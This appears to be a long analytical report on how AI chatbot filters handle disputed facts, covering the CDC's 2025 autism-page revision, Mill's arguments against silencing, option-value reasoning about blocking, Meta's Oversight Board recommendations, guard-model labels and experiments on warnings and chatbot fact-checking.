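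Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers. A jury hears experts from both sides explain their reasons, then weighs their testimony. A chatbot can present experts in this way, but a filter that blocks every answer contradicting a health agency imposes preemption on the user. It also removes the safeguard in Zagzebski's account, which lets people judge for themselves whether an authority deserves their trust. With a filter, the operator makes that judgment.

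### When an authority changes its mind without new evidence

For years the CDC's website told parents that research showed no link between vaccines and autism. On November 19, 2025, the agency changed the page to say that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not excluded a link, according to HealthDay's *Health experts alarmed after CDC revises autism webpage* (2025). The health department, led by the longtime vaccine sceptic Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told ABC News that the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", Good Morning America reported.

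The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" on its page but added an asterisk. In a footnote, the agency said it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, according to NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). A filter that used the page as its reference would have found different verdicts in the heading and the text below it.

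Medical bodies rejected the change within a day. In AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), several of them cited more than 25 years of international research that had found no link. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 studies from seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people (Patient Care Online, 2025).

No vaccine could meet the CDC's new standard, because no study can exclude an effect too small to detect. But studies of millions of children would very probably have found any sizeable effect, so their failure to find one is strong evidence against it. Goldman's other tests also favour the medical bodies. Research teams in seven countries are harder to dismiss as merely repeating one another, and Kennedy had argued for a link long before he took charge of the department.

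An attentive novice could therefore have worked out whom to believe, but a filter's policy may not allow it to do the same. Suppose an operator had defined medical misinformation as anything the CDC contradicts, and the filter looked up the agency's position each day. On November 18 it would have blocked the claim that vaccines may cause autism, but on November 20 it might have allowed that claim and blocked a paediatrician's assurance that they don't. A filter that still enforced its 2024 training labels would have done better because the update wouldn't have affected it, although out-of-date knowledge is usually a defect.

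The dispute has since spread from the website to the U.S. childhood vaccine schedule. In January 2026 the government cut the recommended schedule to resemble Denmark's. The American Academy of Pediatrics and others had sued over changes to vaccine policy, and in March a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports. The case is about whether officials followed the law on how agencies make decisions, so it won't settle what vaccines do.

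The government appealed in May, according to Techdirt. In June President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and advised spacing them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. A group of states is also suing in California over the recommendations, and the government has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Feds Say States Lack Standing To Sue Over HHS Vax Overhaul*. The page on autism seems to have stayed up at least until July, when readers of an online forum were still quoting its new wording in the thread *CDC Website Updated with Vaccines-Autism Claim* (2026).

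Meta had good reasons to consult the CDC in 2020, and few people then would have predicted the CDC's 2025 page. An operator can reduce the risk of relying on one captured agency by consulting several bodies in different countries that examine the evidence separately, and by requiring a person to review the policy when those bodies disagree. This doesn't help when all the bodies lack good evidence, as they did early in the pandemic.

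### Mill on silencing

Even if an operator found a body that stayed reliable, the operator would still need a reason to block that body's critics. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that believing the body isn't enough: "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." He objects to people deciding a question for others and keeping the opposing case from them, not to their feeling certain.

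Mill considers the objection that suppressing a dangerous error is no different from other government action. Governments levy taxes and fight wars based on beliefs that might be wrong, and nobody could do anything if fallible people were forbidden to act.

His answer is that people are entitled to act on a belief because others have been free to refute it and have failed. People who suppress objections to their beliefs destroy their own grounds for confidence. For example, suppose that when a health agency's verdict is wrong, critics publicly refute it within a year 80% of the time, and that nobody ever refutes a correct verdict. If a year passes without a refutation, the odds that the agency is right rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.2, or five. But if filters block every refutation, the public will hear none whether the agency is right or wrong. The factor is then 1 ÷ 1, so a year without a refutation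 is no evidence that the agency is right.

A single chatbot's filter falls far short of this. The physicists who disagreed with the WHO about airborne spread could email its officials and publish papers regardless of what a chatbot was allowed to write. The danger grows as more people, including doctors and scientists, rely on a few chatbots to find objections. If those chatbots' filters all checked claims against the same reference, many people would never see the objections.

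Mill also anticipated the defense that operators block claims for being harmful, whether or not they are false. He replies that the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as its truth. Meta's question about whether a claim would lead people to refuse vaccines has this problem, because judging whether refusal does harm requires knowing how well the vaccine works and how often it injures people, which is what the critics dispute.

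A company can still stop its chatbot from telling someone that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix. Mill thought the setting of a statement mattered. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow punishment for someone who shouted it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A person holding the two bottles is about to act on the chatbot's answer, and blocking that answer doesn't stop chemists from debating the reaction. An answer that weighs the evidence for a laboratory leak is much more like the newspaper article.

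### Blocking for the user's own good

Mill assumed that people generally reason better when they hear more, but courts don't always assume this. A judge may keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury, expecting that jurors would give it too much weight. *Epistemic Paternalism* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2013) defends such interference, arguing that people often end up with worse beliefs when they have more freedom to inquire as they like.

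On the account in Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe or understand. A truth filter clearly interferes, and operators rarely ask users whether they want one. The purpose is less certain. A company that blocks medical claims to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity is protecting itself, so it can't appeal to a defence of paternalism.

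The interference must meet two more conditions to be justified. The company has to show that everyone affected is highly likely to be better off than under the alternatives. The company's other reasons, such as concern for the user's health, must also not count against interfering. Croce notes that Ahlstrom-Vij allows exceptions to the second condition, since a weak practical objection may not outweigh a large gain in knowledge.

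An operator could plausibly meet both conditions for the claim that 5G spreads COVID-19, if warnings had failed to correct it. For a contested claim, the operator can't show that users are highly likely to end up with better beliefs, because it doesn't know which belief is better. Judges are in a stronger position because they know what the jury isn't hearing, follow public rules, and work in front of lawyers for both sides who can object.

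Croce also doubts that experts are the right people to interfere. In his example, a distracted mathematician tells her student to work through a solved problem for himself, then forgets and blurts out the solution a week later. She knows the mathematics but misjudges what the student needs. A health agency might likewise understand myocarditis but know nothing about the person asking, who could be a parent deciding on a vaccine, a student writing an essay or a patient with chest pain. A filter that always applies the agency's verdict treats all three alike.

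### What developers and governments name as the reference

AI companies' rules for how their chatbots handle disputed facts differ in whose judgment they rely on. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks its Claude models to match their confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app tell the chatbot to avoid medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus, as part of a rule against inaccuracies that could cause serious harm.

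In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order setting requirements for the language models the American government buys. They must be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

| Text | Reference for disputed facts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Reliable sources, with attention in proportion to support |
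| Anthropic's constitution | Evidence and sound reasoning, even against official bodies |
| Google's Gemini guidelines | Established consensus, for medical information |
| US order of July 2025 | None named |

None of these texts lets a particular agency decide what is true. A chatbot that followed OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's rule should have kept telling parents that vaccines don't cause autism after the CDC changed its page, because neither the evidence nor the medical consensus had changed.

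The rules would be harder to apply in a filter than in a chatbot. Anthropic's rule relies on the model to weigh evidence, which a large chatbot can do in an answer that the user can then question. A small filter that returns only a score can't explain its reasoning, and it may have little information about the subject. Google's standard is easier for outsiders to check, since they can look up what medical bodies have concluded. But there is no consensus on the laboratory question or on the size of masks' effect, so an operator who applied the standard faithfully would have to let both sides through.

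The American order could cause trouble for companies that sell to the government. Suppose the health department buys a chatbot, and it tells an employee that vaccines do not cause autism. The company can cite decades of studies. The department can reply that its own agency considers the question open, and that the order requires the chatbot to acknowledge the uncertainty. The order doesn't settle whose information counts as reliable, and the company would be disputing this with its own customer.

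## Whether a wrong block can be found and undone

Every source of verdicts is sometimes wrong, so an operator also has to consider what happens after a mistake. A wrong block that lasts a week does less damage than one that lasts for years. Reversibility is how fully and how soon people can notice a wrong decision and undo it. It depends on three questions:

1. Can anyone notice the mistake?
2. Can the operator change the decision?
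3. Can anyone make good the loss?

An operator may be able to rewrite a policy in minutes, but only if somebody knows that it is wrong. The correction does not help a person who has already acted without the blocked answer.

The third question is a matter of degree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time passes. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if whatever can be done is not enough. By that standard, a death is irreparable, unlike the loss when a student hands in an essay a day late.

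### A removed post and a blocked answer

When Meta removed a post about COVID-19, the author knew what they had written and could tell the company they disagreed. Meta didn't promise to review the appeal, but it restored 1.3 million posts this way. Warning authors before removal can also help. Over 12 weeks in 2023, Meta sent such warnings about 100million pieces of content, and users deleted their posts more than 20% of the time, according to the Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report*. The Board thought this protected speech, because authors could make the same point within the rules. Some of them may have given up on a post that was acceptable.

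A chatbot user is less able to notice a wrong block. If the filter blocks the answer, the user never reads it and can't judge whether it was correct. The stock refusal may also look like the chatbot's own decision. If the filter blocks the question, the user knows what they asked but can't know what the chatbot would have replied.

Operators hear more about false answers the filter lets through than about true answers it blocks, because users can check a false answer, complain about it or post a screenshot, but they can't show anyone an answer they never received. An operator who adjusts the filter in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it stricter, even if wrong blocks are the bigger problem.

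A blocked answer is easier to make up for than a removed post. By the time a post is restored, everyone may have stopped discussing the subject. When Meta ended its 107-day ban on claims that the virus was man-made, it could not bring back the conversations people would have had in the meantime. A user whose answer is blocked can rephrase the question, try another chatbot or look the matter up, often within a minute, but has no reason to do so without suspecting that something is missing. For example, a young man who asks about chest pain after a vaccination and gets only general advice to rest may go to bed without looking further.

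### Irreversible harm on both sides

Letting a falsehood through can also do permanent damage. According to the Oversight Board, the WHO advised Meta that a declared health emergency can bring "a high risk of irreversible physical harm to individuals". A company can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a later correction can't help someone who has died after relying on a false cure.

That comparison is unfair because it compares the harm done by a falsehood with the decision to remove a post. The decision to allow a falsehood is just as easy to change, and the harm done by removing a true warning can be just as permanent. Sunstein makes a similar point about environmental rules in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, warning that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides and that regulation itself may cause them. Even when a mistake could kill someone, an operator therefore still has to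 compare how likely and how serious each mistake is.

However, blocking a claim might also make it harder for anyone to find out whether the claim is true.

### Option value

Economists have studied a similar problem with land. In separate 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry asked when it is better to postpone an irreversible decision.

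Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. An owner can develop a tract of land now or later, but can't undo the development. The owner doesn't yet know whether the land will be worth more developed or wild, but will find out before the second period. An owner who builds now can't use that information when it arrives, while one who waits can. The value of being able to use it is the option value:

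option value = average result of choosing after the answer arrives − average result of the best choice made without it.

Option value is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat a positive option value as a kind of tax on building now. Analysts who forget that more information is coming leave out this tax and make building look better than it is. The owner should still build now if the immediate benefit is large enough to outweigh the tax.

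### A two-period example

Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being false. In each period, blocking it gains 10 if it is false and costs 20 if it is true, and letting it through counts as 0. The average gain from blocking for one period is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

An operator who considers only the present should therefore block. The threshold rule gives the same result, since the 0.7 chance that the claim is false exceeds the threshold of 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or about 0.67.

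Now suppose there are two periods, and open discussion would settle the question before the second. An operator that lets the claim through gains nothing in the first period. In the second, it knows the answer and blocks the claim only if it is false, so its total gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

An operator who blocks gains 1 in the first period. Let L be the probability that the question is settled anyway and that the operator learns the answer. If so, the second period is worth 7, as before. If not, the operator knows no more than it did at the start, goes on blocking and gains another 1. Its average total is

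1 + 7 × L + 1 × (1 − L) = 2 + 6L.

| L, the chance of learning the answer despite the block | Total from blocking | Total from not blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 7 |
| 5/6 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |

The second decision is worth 7 if made with the answer and 1 if made without it, so the option value of learning the answer is 6. A block that prevents anyone from learning the answer gives up those 6 units to gain 1 in the first period. If L is the probability that the answer is learned despite the block, the expected loss is 6(1 − L), and blocking is worse unless L exceeds 5/6.

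Unlike the landowner, who will get the information but can no longer use it, the filter's operator can change its policy at any time but may never get the information. If the answer is certain to arrive despite the block, L is 1 and blocking is the better choice, 8 to 7.

With H for the harm that blocking a falsehood prevents, C for the harm of blocking a truth and p for the chance that the claim is false, the same steps show that blocking is better when

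p × H > (2 − L) × (1 − p) × C.

If L is 1, this is the earlier threshold rule. If L is 0, the operator should give double weight to the harm of blocking a truth, because the mistake will last for both periods. Over ten periods, that harm would count ten times.

The formula can also favor blocking. If the falsehood injured enough people to raise H from 10 to 30, the left side would be 21 and the right side at most 12, so blocking would be better even if it ended all inquiry. Blocking is also better for the claim that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix, because p is almost 1 and the right side is close to zero. Waiting for more discussion would be pointless, since everyone competent already knows the answer.

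### Does blocking slow inquiry?

The case for waiting depends on how much less people learn when a filter blocks a claim. The example used the optimistic assumption that open discussion always settles the question in time. If discussion settles it only with probability M, and the operator otherwise starts blocking in the second period, then letting the claim through yields 1 + 6M. That is better than blocking only if M exceeds L by more than 1/6.

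The origin of COVID-19 almost certainly fails that test over any short period. Five years of largely open argument did not settle it, so M is small and L can't be much smaller. Option value is a better argument against blocking when evidence could soon provide an answer, as with a suspected side effect of a new vaccine. (A small M does nothing to justify blocking, of course. The operator still has to show that p is high enough.)

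Some of the pandemic record suggests that blocking does little to slow research. Meta's list covered claims of guaranteed cures for COVID-19, yet researchers ran large trials of ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine and found that neither drug helped. While the company was removing claims that the virus was man-made, scientists publicly called for an investigation and the American president ordered one. The WHO took 635 days to describe the virus as airborne even though its critics could write to it and publish freely, so a slow correction doesn't prove that anyone blocked the critics.

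Other evidence points the other way, but it is mostly testimony, and none of it measures how much longer it took anyone to discover a fact. In Europe, people told the Oversight Board they worried that removals would stifle debate on matters of public concern. In Asia, the Board heard that governments had used the threat of misinformation to target news organisations and shut down dissent. The Board itself warned of governments trying to control conversations about the pandemic's origins.

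How much a wrong block hinders its own correction probably depends on who would discover the error. Doctors can run a drug trial without a chatbot's help. Rare side effects, however, often come to light when patients and doctors suspect a connection to a drug and report it. A patient whose chatbot is blocked from mentioning heart inflammation is a little less likely to make that connection. One filter would hardly change the number of reports, but many filters blocking the same claim might reduce it.

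Even if inquiry continues undisturbed, the operator still has to learn the result and change the filter. L is therefore the probability that people settle the question despite the block, multiplied by the probability that the operator then does both. If the first is 95% and the second 80%, L is 76%, below the 5/6 required for blocking in the example.

Meta's handling of its list suggests that the second probability can be low. When the Oversight Board asked whether the company had re-evaluated its 80 banned claims, Meta replied that it had no information showing that any were no longer false or harmful. But it hadn't asked the health authorities or anyone else, so its reply could have been true even if some of the bans were mistaken.

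### What the Oversight Board advised

Most of the Board's advice in April 2023 concerned this second probability. The Board accepted that Meta couldn't consult widely on each claim in the first months of the emergency, but wanted it to review each claim afterwards on a published timetable, for example every three or six months. The Board said Meta should consult virologists, immunologists, misinformation researchers and experts on free expression, hear dissenting scientists, and let members of the public challenge a verdict. Meta should then give the Board its reasons for keeping or dropping each claim and disclose any part governments had played.

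Meta published its response that June, and Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a list updated in June 2026, shows what became of each item.

| The Board's advice | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Review every claim on a public timetable | Declined |
| Consult a wider range of experts | Declined |
| Let the public challenge a verdict | Declined |
| Define "false" by the best evidence at the last review | Adopted in full |
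| Keep a public log of changes to the list | Adopted in part |
| Send an appeal against a fact-check to a different fact-checker | Declined |
| Let ordinary users appeal against a fact-check within the app | Adopted in part |

Meta cited the end of the emergency and also said it would rather gather opinions from "representative sources" than spend resources on a process open to unlimited comments. The Board had wanted a change log partly so that people who disagreed with a health authority could see what had changed and contest it. Meta responded that it would archive the claims it no longer enforced.

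Meta refused independent appeals because there were few fact-checkers, and it wanted them to spend their time on viral posts instead of checking one another's ratings. If two fact-checkers happened to rate the same post differently, Meta applied the milder rating. But someone who thought a fact-checker had misunderstood a medical paper still had to persuade that fact-checker.

The problem extends beyond fact-checks. The Board has since recommended that Meta stop its human reviewers from deciding appeals against their own decisions. Meta said in January 2026 that it was assessing whether this was feasible, and in June it still listed the work as in progress. Meta had earlier declined to explain publicly how it ranks appeals and closes some automatically. The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of error if nobody reads the appeal or if the person who made the mistake judges it.

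### Correction procedures for AI filters

An operator could apply most of this advice to a chatbot's filter, but would first need a written list of the claims it blocks. Developers do publish successive versions of their categories. MLCommons numbers the versions of its hazard list, and Meta has changed the categories across several generations of Llama Guard. Such records can show that a developer added an elections category, but not when a filter started treating "COVID-19 is airborne" as true, because no category mentions that claim and the filter learned its verdict from somewhere in the training data.

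A useful change log would list each blocked claim's exact wording, the evidence against it, the date of the last review and the reason for any change. None of the published filters described so far appears to come with one. A log would be fairly easy to keep for filters like SingGuard, which receive their policy when they run, because the operator could publish the policy's text and save each old version.

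Users also need to be told when a filter blocks an answer. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety can supply a category name, which helps if the operator passes it on. A better notice would state that a filter withheld an answer and give the rule it applied, the date of that rule's last review and a way to object. It should not describe the answer as false if the operator blocked it only as a precaution.

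Detailed block notices can help people evade a filter. Someone seeking weapon instructions could use each notice to work out which words to change. That is a good reason to give less detail when blocking weapons requests, but a much weaker one when blocking questions about disputed facts, where the person asking usually wants to know what the evidence shows.

Reviewing an appeal requires the withheld answer, so the operator would have to keep a log of each answer the filter blocked, the score the filter gave it, and the version of the policy in force. The reviewer should be a person, or at least a system that didn't learn from the same labels as the filter, since a similar model may repeat the mistake. The reviewer also needs the power to question the policy. Otherwise, when the policy is mistaken, an appeal can establish only that the filter applied it correctly.

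Logs of medical and political questions are sensitive, and a leak could do more harm than the blocks. An operator could reduce the risk by removing names, restricting access and deleting entries after a month. It also doesn't need to read every entry. In the earlier example, a filter blocked 47,600 of every million messages, and 83% of the blocks were wrong. Checking a random sample of 500 blocks would usually be enough to estimate that percentage to within about three points. Random checks also find mistakes that no user has noticed, which appeals cannot do.

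A sudden change in the number of blocks can also be a sign of wrong blocks. The Board asked Meta to build a system that detects when a banned symbol causes a surge in removals of acceptable posts, and Meta said in August 2025 that it was assessing the idea. A filter's operator could watch for similar surges in blocks on particular subjects. On January 3, 2026, a jump in blocked answers about Venezuela would have been a reason to check the news before assuming that a rumour was spreading.

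If a verdict expires after six months unless somebody renews it, a block won't continue indefinitely just because the operator forgot about it. The Board has recommended something similar for Meta's temporary exceptions to its rules, asking the company to announce how long each will last and when it ends. Meta partly adopted the recommendation. No developer of a published filter appears to put an expiry date on a factual verdict.

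Six months would be a reasonable starting interval for reviewing medical claims. If a list of 80 claims went out of date as quickly as the medical reviews that Shojania and colleagues followed, about 12 entries would need attention within a year and 18 within two. Many entries, such as the claim that face masks contain worms, would last much longer because nobody expects new evidence for them. Claims about a new disease would need more frequent review in its first months.

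Expiry is also risky, because a dangerous falsehood could return if the reviewer misses the deadline. An operator could exempt the few claims that are both beyond dispute and immediately dangerous, such as the one about bleach and ammonia, and let all other blocks lapse by default.

These procedures work best when one company runs the filter and can update it for everyone. But many operators download a filter and run their own copy. If the developer finds a mistake in the training labels, it can release a corrected version but can't make operators install it. A small company that set up its chatbot two years ago may keep enforcing the old verdict long after the developer has withdrawn it.

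## Alternatives to blocking

An outdated filter does less damage by adding a warning to an answer than by blocking the answer, because the user can still read it and judge whether the warning makes sense. But warnings and other mild measures can replace blocking only if they protect people well enough, which depends on how people respond to them.

### A third verdict

A filter with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" must assign one of them to every doubtful text. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness is open to dispute. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers created this label by splitting their training data in half and using one half to train two models, one biased towards labelling doubtful texts unsafe and the other towards labelling them safe. They then ran both models on the other half and marked a text "controversial" if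 the two labels differed. Finally, they swapped the halves and repeated the process.

This method finds texts that are borderline under the policy, but it would miss many disputed facts. For example, if the training labels still contained the 2020 verdict on airborne spread, both models would probably learn it and agree.

The operator still has to decide what to do with the middle label. The Qwen Team scored its 8-billion-parameter filter both ways on existing sets of users' messages. The results for two of the sets are F1 scores, for which 100 is perfect:

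| Test set | "Controversial" counts as unsafe | "Controversial" counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| NVIDIA's Aegis set | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The filter gave the same verdicts in both columns. The scores differ because the people who labelled NVIDIA's set apparently counted more borderline messages as unsafe. The filter's advertised average of 90.0 across seven English sets uses whichever setting scored better on each one. Using either setting for all seven would give an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing filter. An operator can't switch settings after seeing the answers, so 86 is the fairer figure for someone who doesn't yet know which setting suits their users.

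*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) introduced a middle label, "Needs Caution", in NVIDIA's dataset so that annotators wouldn't have to call an ambiguous message unsafe and get it blocked. Annotators used it 3,461 times in about 26,000 examples, more than any other label except "safe". The label was needed, since annotators agreed with one another only about 74% of the time.

The researchers then trained a defensive version of Llama Guard to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a permissive version to treat it as safe. The defensive version had the higher F1 score on NVIDIA's own test (0.85 against 0.76), and the permissive one did better on OpenAI's (0.77 against 0.68). But the two versions were almost identical on every test in how well they ranked unsafe texts above safe ones, regardless of the threshold. They ranked messages by risk in largely the same way but differed in how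 risky a message had to be before they classified it as unsafe.

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades harm more finely, rating answers on 11 topics, including misinformation, from 0 (safe) to 4. The rating depends partly on whether an answer discusses a harmful act, explains how to do it or encourages it, and on whether the answer includes warnings. For invasions of privacy, discussion counts as level 1, general instructions as level 2, detailed instructions as level 3 and instructions ready to act on as level 4.

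An operator can't get the same information about severity by raising the threshold of an ordinary filter. Yin and colleagues tested filters on 988 answers whose severity experts had rated. The probability a filter assigned to "unsafe" was only weakly related to severity, and the filters were overconfident about mild cases. A filter can be almost certain that an answer breaks a rule even if the answer would do very little harm.

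The laboratory answer would probably get a low severity rating, because it discusses evidence and doesn't tell anyone to do anything. A flat assertion that the moon landings were faked would probably get a low rating too. Severity levels therefore let an operator ignore harmless claims without deciding whether they are true.

In all these systems, the middle verdict is useful only if the product handles it differently from the other verdicts. Blocking "controversial" texts just lowers the threshold for blocking, and letting them through unchanged raises it. The obvious third response is to show the answer with a warning.

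### Warning labels

Most research on warnings has been done on social media, and He, Horne and Nevo (2026) summarise it in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They cite a 2023 review in which the psychologists Cameron Martel and David Rand found that fact-checkers' labels reduce people's belief in misinformation and their willingness to share it. In 2024 Martel and Rand reported that the labels influence even people who distrust fact-checkers. The effects are sometimes modest, though, and may not last.

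Labels also change how people see posts without them. People may believe a false post because nobody has labelled it, which Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called the implied truth effect. This inference is partly reasonable. Suppose 20 of 100 posts are false, and fact-checkers label only 10 of the false ones. Of the 90 unlabelled posts, 80 are true, so the chance that an unlabelled post is true rises from 80% to 89%. But readers who rely on this will also become more confident in the 10 false posts that fact-checkers missed. If fact-checkers find only two of the 20, the chance rises only to 82%, and a reader who treats a missing label as approval gives it far too much weight. A chatbot that attaches warnings to a few answers may lead users to make the same inference about the rest.

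Meta tried to avoid this problem, and the work of judging each post, by labelling every post about COVID-19. Software found the posts and added a link to official information with a general statement, for example that some unapproved treatments may cause serious harm. The Oversight Board describes a global experiment that Meta then ran on these neutral labels. One group of users kept seeing them without limit. Other groups saw each label at most once every three days, once every 30 days, or never.

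When Meta showed some groups of users fewer labels, COVID-19 misinformation did not become significantly more common in any of those groups, and Meta stopped using the labels. This is limited evidence against neutral labels, because Meta measured how much misinformation was on the platform, and a label could change what people believe without changing that amount. Meta also found that users who saw each label once every 30 days had the highest click-through rate to the official information, but this rate is per label shown, so users who saw many more labels may still have clicked more often in total.

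Meta used a stronger warning for posts that fact-checkers rated false or altered, covering them with a screen that users had to click through. In the 90 days before December 9, 2022, 10% of Facebook users and 43% of Instagram users clicked through to the post. Across all fact-checked posts, 3% of Facebook users and 19% of Instagram users clicked "See Why" to get the reason.

A chatbot could use such a screen for answers that its filter now blocks. Most people might never look behind it, but they would know an answer existed, and someone with chest pain could choose to read it. The figures also suggest that the reasons for the warning have to be in the warning itself, since most people won't go to another page to find them.

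### When the warning is wrong

If AI writes the warnings, some of them will be wrong. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such errors in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, and others saw, or could choose to see, fact-checks by ChatGPT.

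ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false, and was unsure about 13. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, but ChatGPT's did not improve it.

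Two harmful effects don't show up in the averages. Among participants who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts, belief in the true headlines that it had called false was 12.75 points lower than among people who saw no fact-check, and belief in the false headlines that it was unsure about was 9.12 points higher. The increase is a reason for caution about having filters label claims "disputed" or "unverified", because readers may take an admission of doubt as a sign that a claim has some truth to it. But the increase was measured on only two headlines, and its uncertainty range is about 2 to 16 points.

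The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is obsolete and could not look anything up, so its error rate can't be used to judge current models. He and colleagues used GPT-5.1 with live web search, setting up some chatbots to use left-leaning sources and others to use right-leaning ones. In two experiments with 705 Americans in total, participants rated how much they trusted political headlines, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again.

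When the chatbot was right, participants' trust in the headlines moved in the right direction, even if the chatbot's political leaning was opposite to their own. When it was wrong or inconclusive, trust still changed significantly. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from thinking again. After several generations of progress, models make fewer mistakes, but people still tend to believe those mistakes, which was the basic problem in DeVerna's experiment.

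### Choosing between a warning and a block

The threshold rule can include a warning too. Let s be the share of H, the harm that blocking a false claim prevents, that a warning would also prevent. Let t be the share of C, the harm that blocking a true claim causes, that a warning would also cause. With p again the chance that the claim is false,

average loss from a warning = p × (1 − s) × H + (1 − p) × t × C.

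In the earlier example, two doctors agreed that the claim about vaccines and heart inflammation had a 70% chance of being false. Suppose a warning prevents a quarter of the harm from a false claim (s = 0.25) and does a tenth as much harm as a block when the claim is true (t = 0.1).

| | Loss from blocking | Loss from a warning | Loss from allowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor (H = 9, C = 1) | 0.30 | 4.76 | 6.30 |
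| Second doctor (H = 1, C = 4) | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The second doctor now prefers a warning to allowing the claim without one. The first still wants to block it, because a warning would leave three-quarters of a large harm in place. With these numbers, a warning is the second doctor's best choice if the claim has about a 62% to 83% chance of being false. For the first doctor, the range is about 4% to 12%. A milder option therefore doesn't settle the disagreement over values, but it gives both a better response to some claims.

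A warning can be the best choice only if s is greater than t. If they are equal, the formula becomes

(1 − s) × loss from allowing + s × loss from blocking,

which is a weighted average of the other two losses and so can't be lower than both. If readers discount a true claim as heavily as a false one whenever a warning appears, s and t will be about equal, and the operator might as well choose between blocking and allowing.

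In the experiments, people followed wrong fact-checks as well as right ones. Readers have a better chance of catching a wrong warning if it gives its evidence, because they can notice when the evidence is weak or irrelevant. The warning "This claim is disputed" gives them nothing to check. A patient with chest pain who reads "Trials with 20,000 vaccinated people found no such cases, but they were too small to rule out a rare effect" can see that the question is open and that they should tell a doctor about the pain.

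### Corrections inside the answer

A chatbot can give that kind of explanation in its answer, with no separate label. TWGuard's labelling rule relies on this by leaving sensitive topics to the chatbot. But the chatbot may repeat a falsehood instead of correcting it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tests chatbots with prompts based on claims it has found to be false. In August 2024, ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts, debunked the claim in 51% and repeated it in 18%, according to The Decoder. A year later, they declined none, debunked the claim in 65% and repeated it in 35%. That is 14 more corrections and 17 more falsehoods per 100 prompts.

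Whether that was an improvement depends on how much worse it is to mislead someone than to leave a question unanswered. The companies had also given their chatbots web search that year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), so answering more often may not account for the whole change.

Chatbots did better in a different test in July 2026. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers from NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access.

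On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Meta AI failed on one question because it presented an invented magazine report as real and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

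NPR judged only the gist of each answer, so a debunking it counted as correct could still contain wrong details. Such errors may be common. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

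Every story in NPR's test was also false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%. But chatbots sometimes deny true stories too. In January 2026, ChatGPT said the capture of Nicolás Maduro hadn't happened, rejecting the premise of the question just as it rightly did with the monastery. A fair test would include surprising stories that are true.

Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, published less favourable results the same month. From February 2026 it put questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini just before publishing its fact-checks, and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, including answers from Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini that a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window was real.

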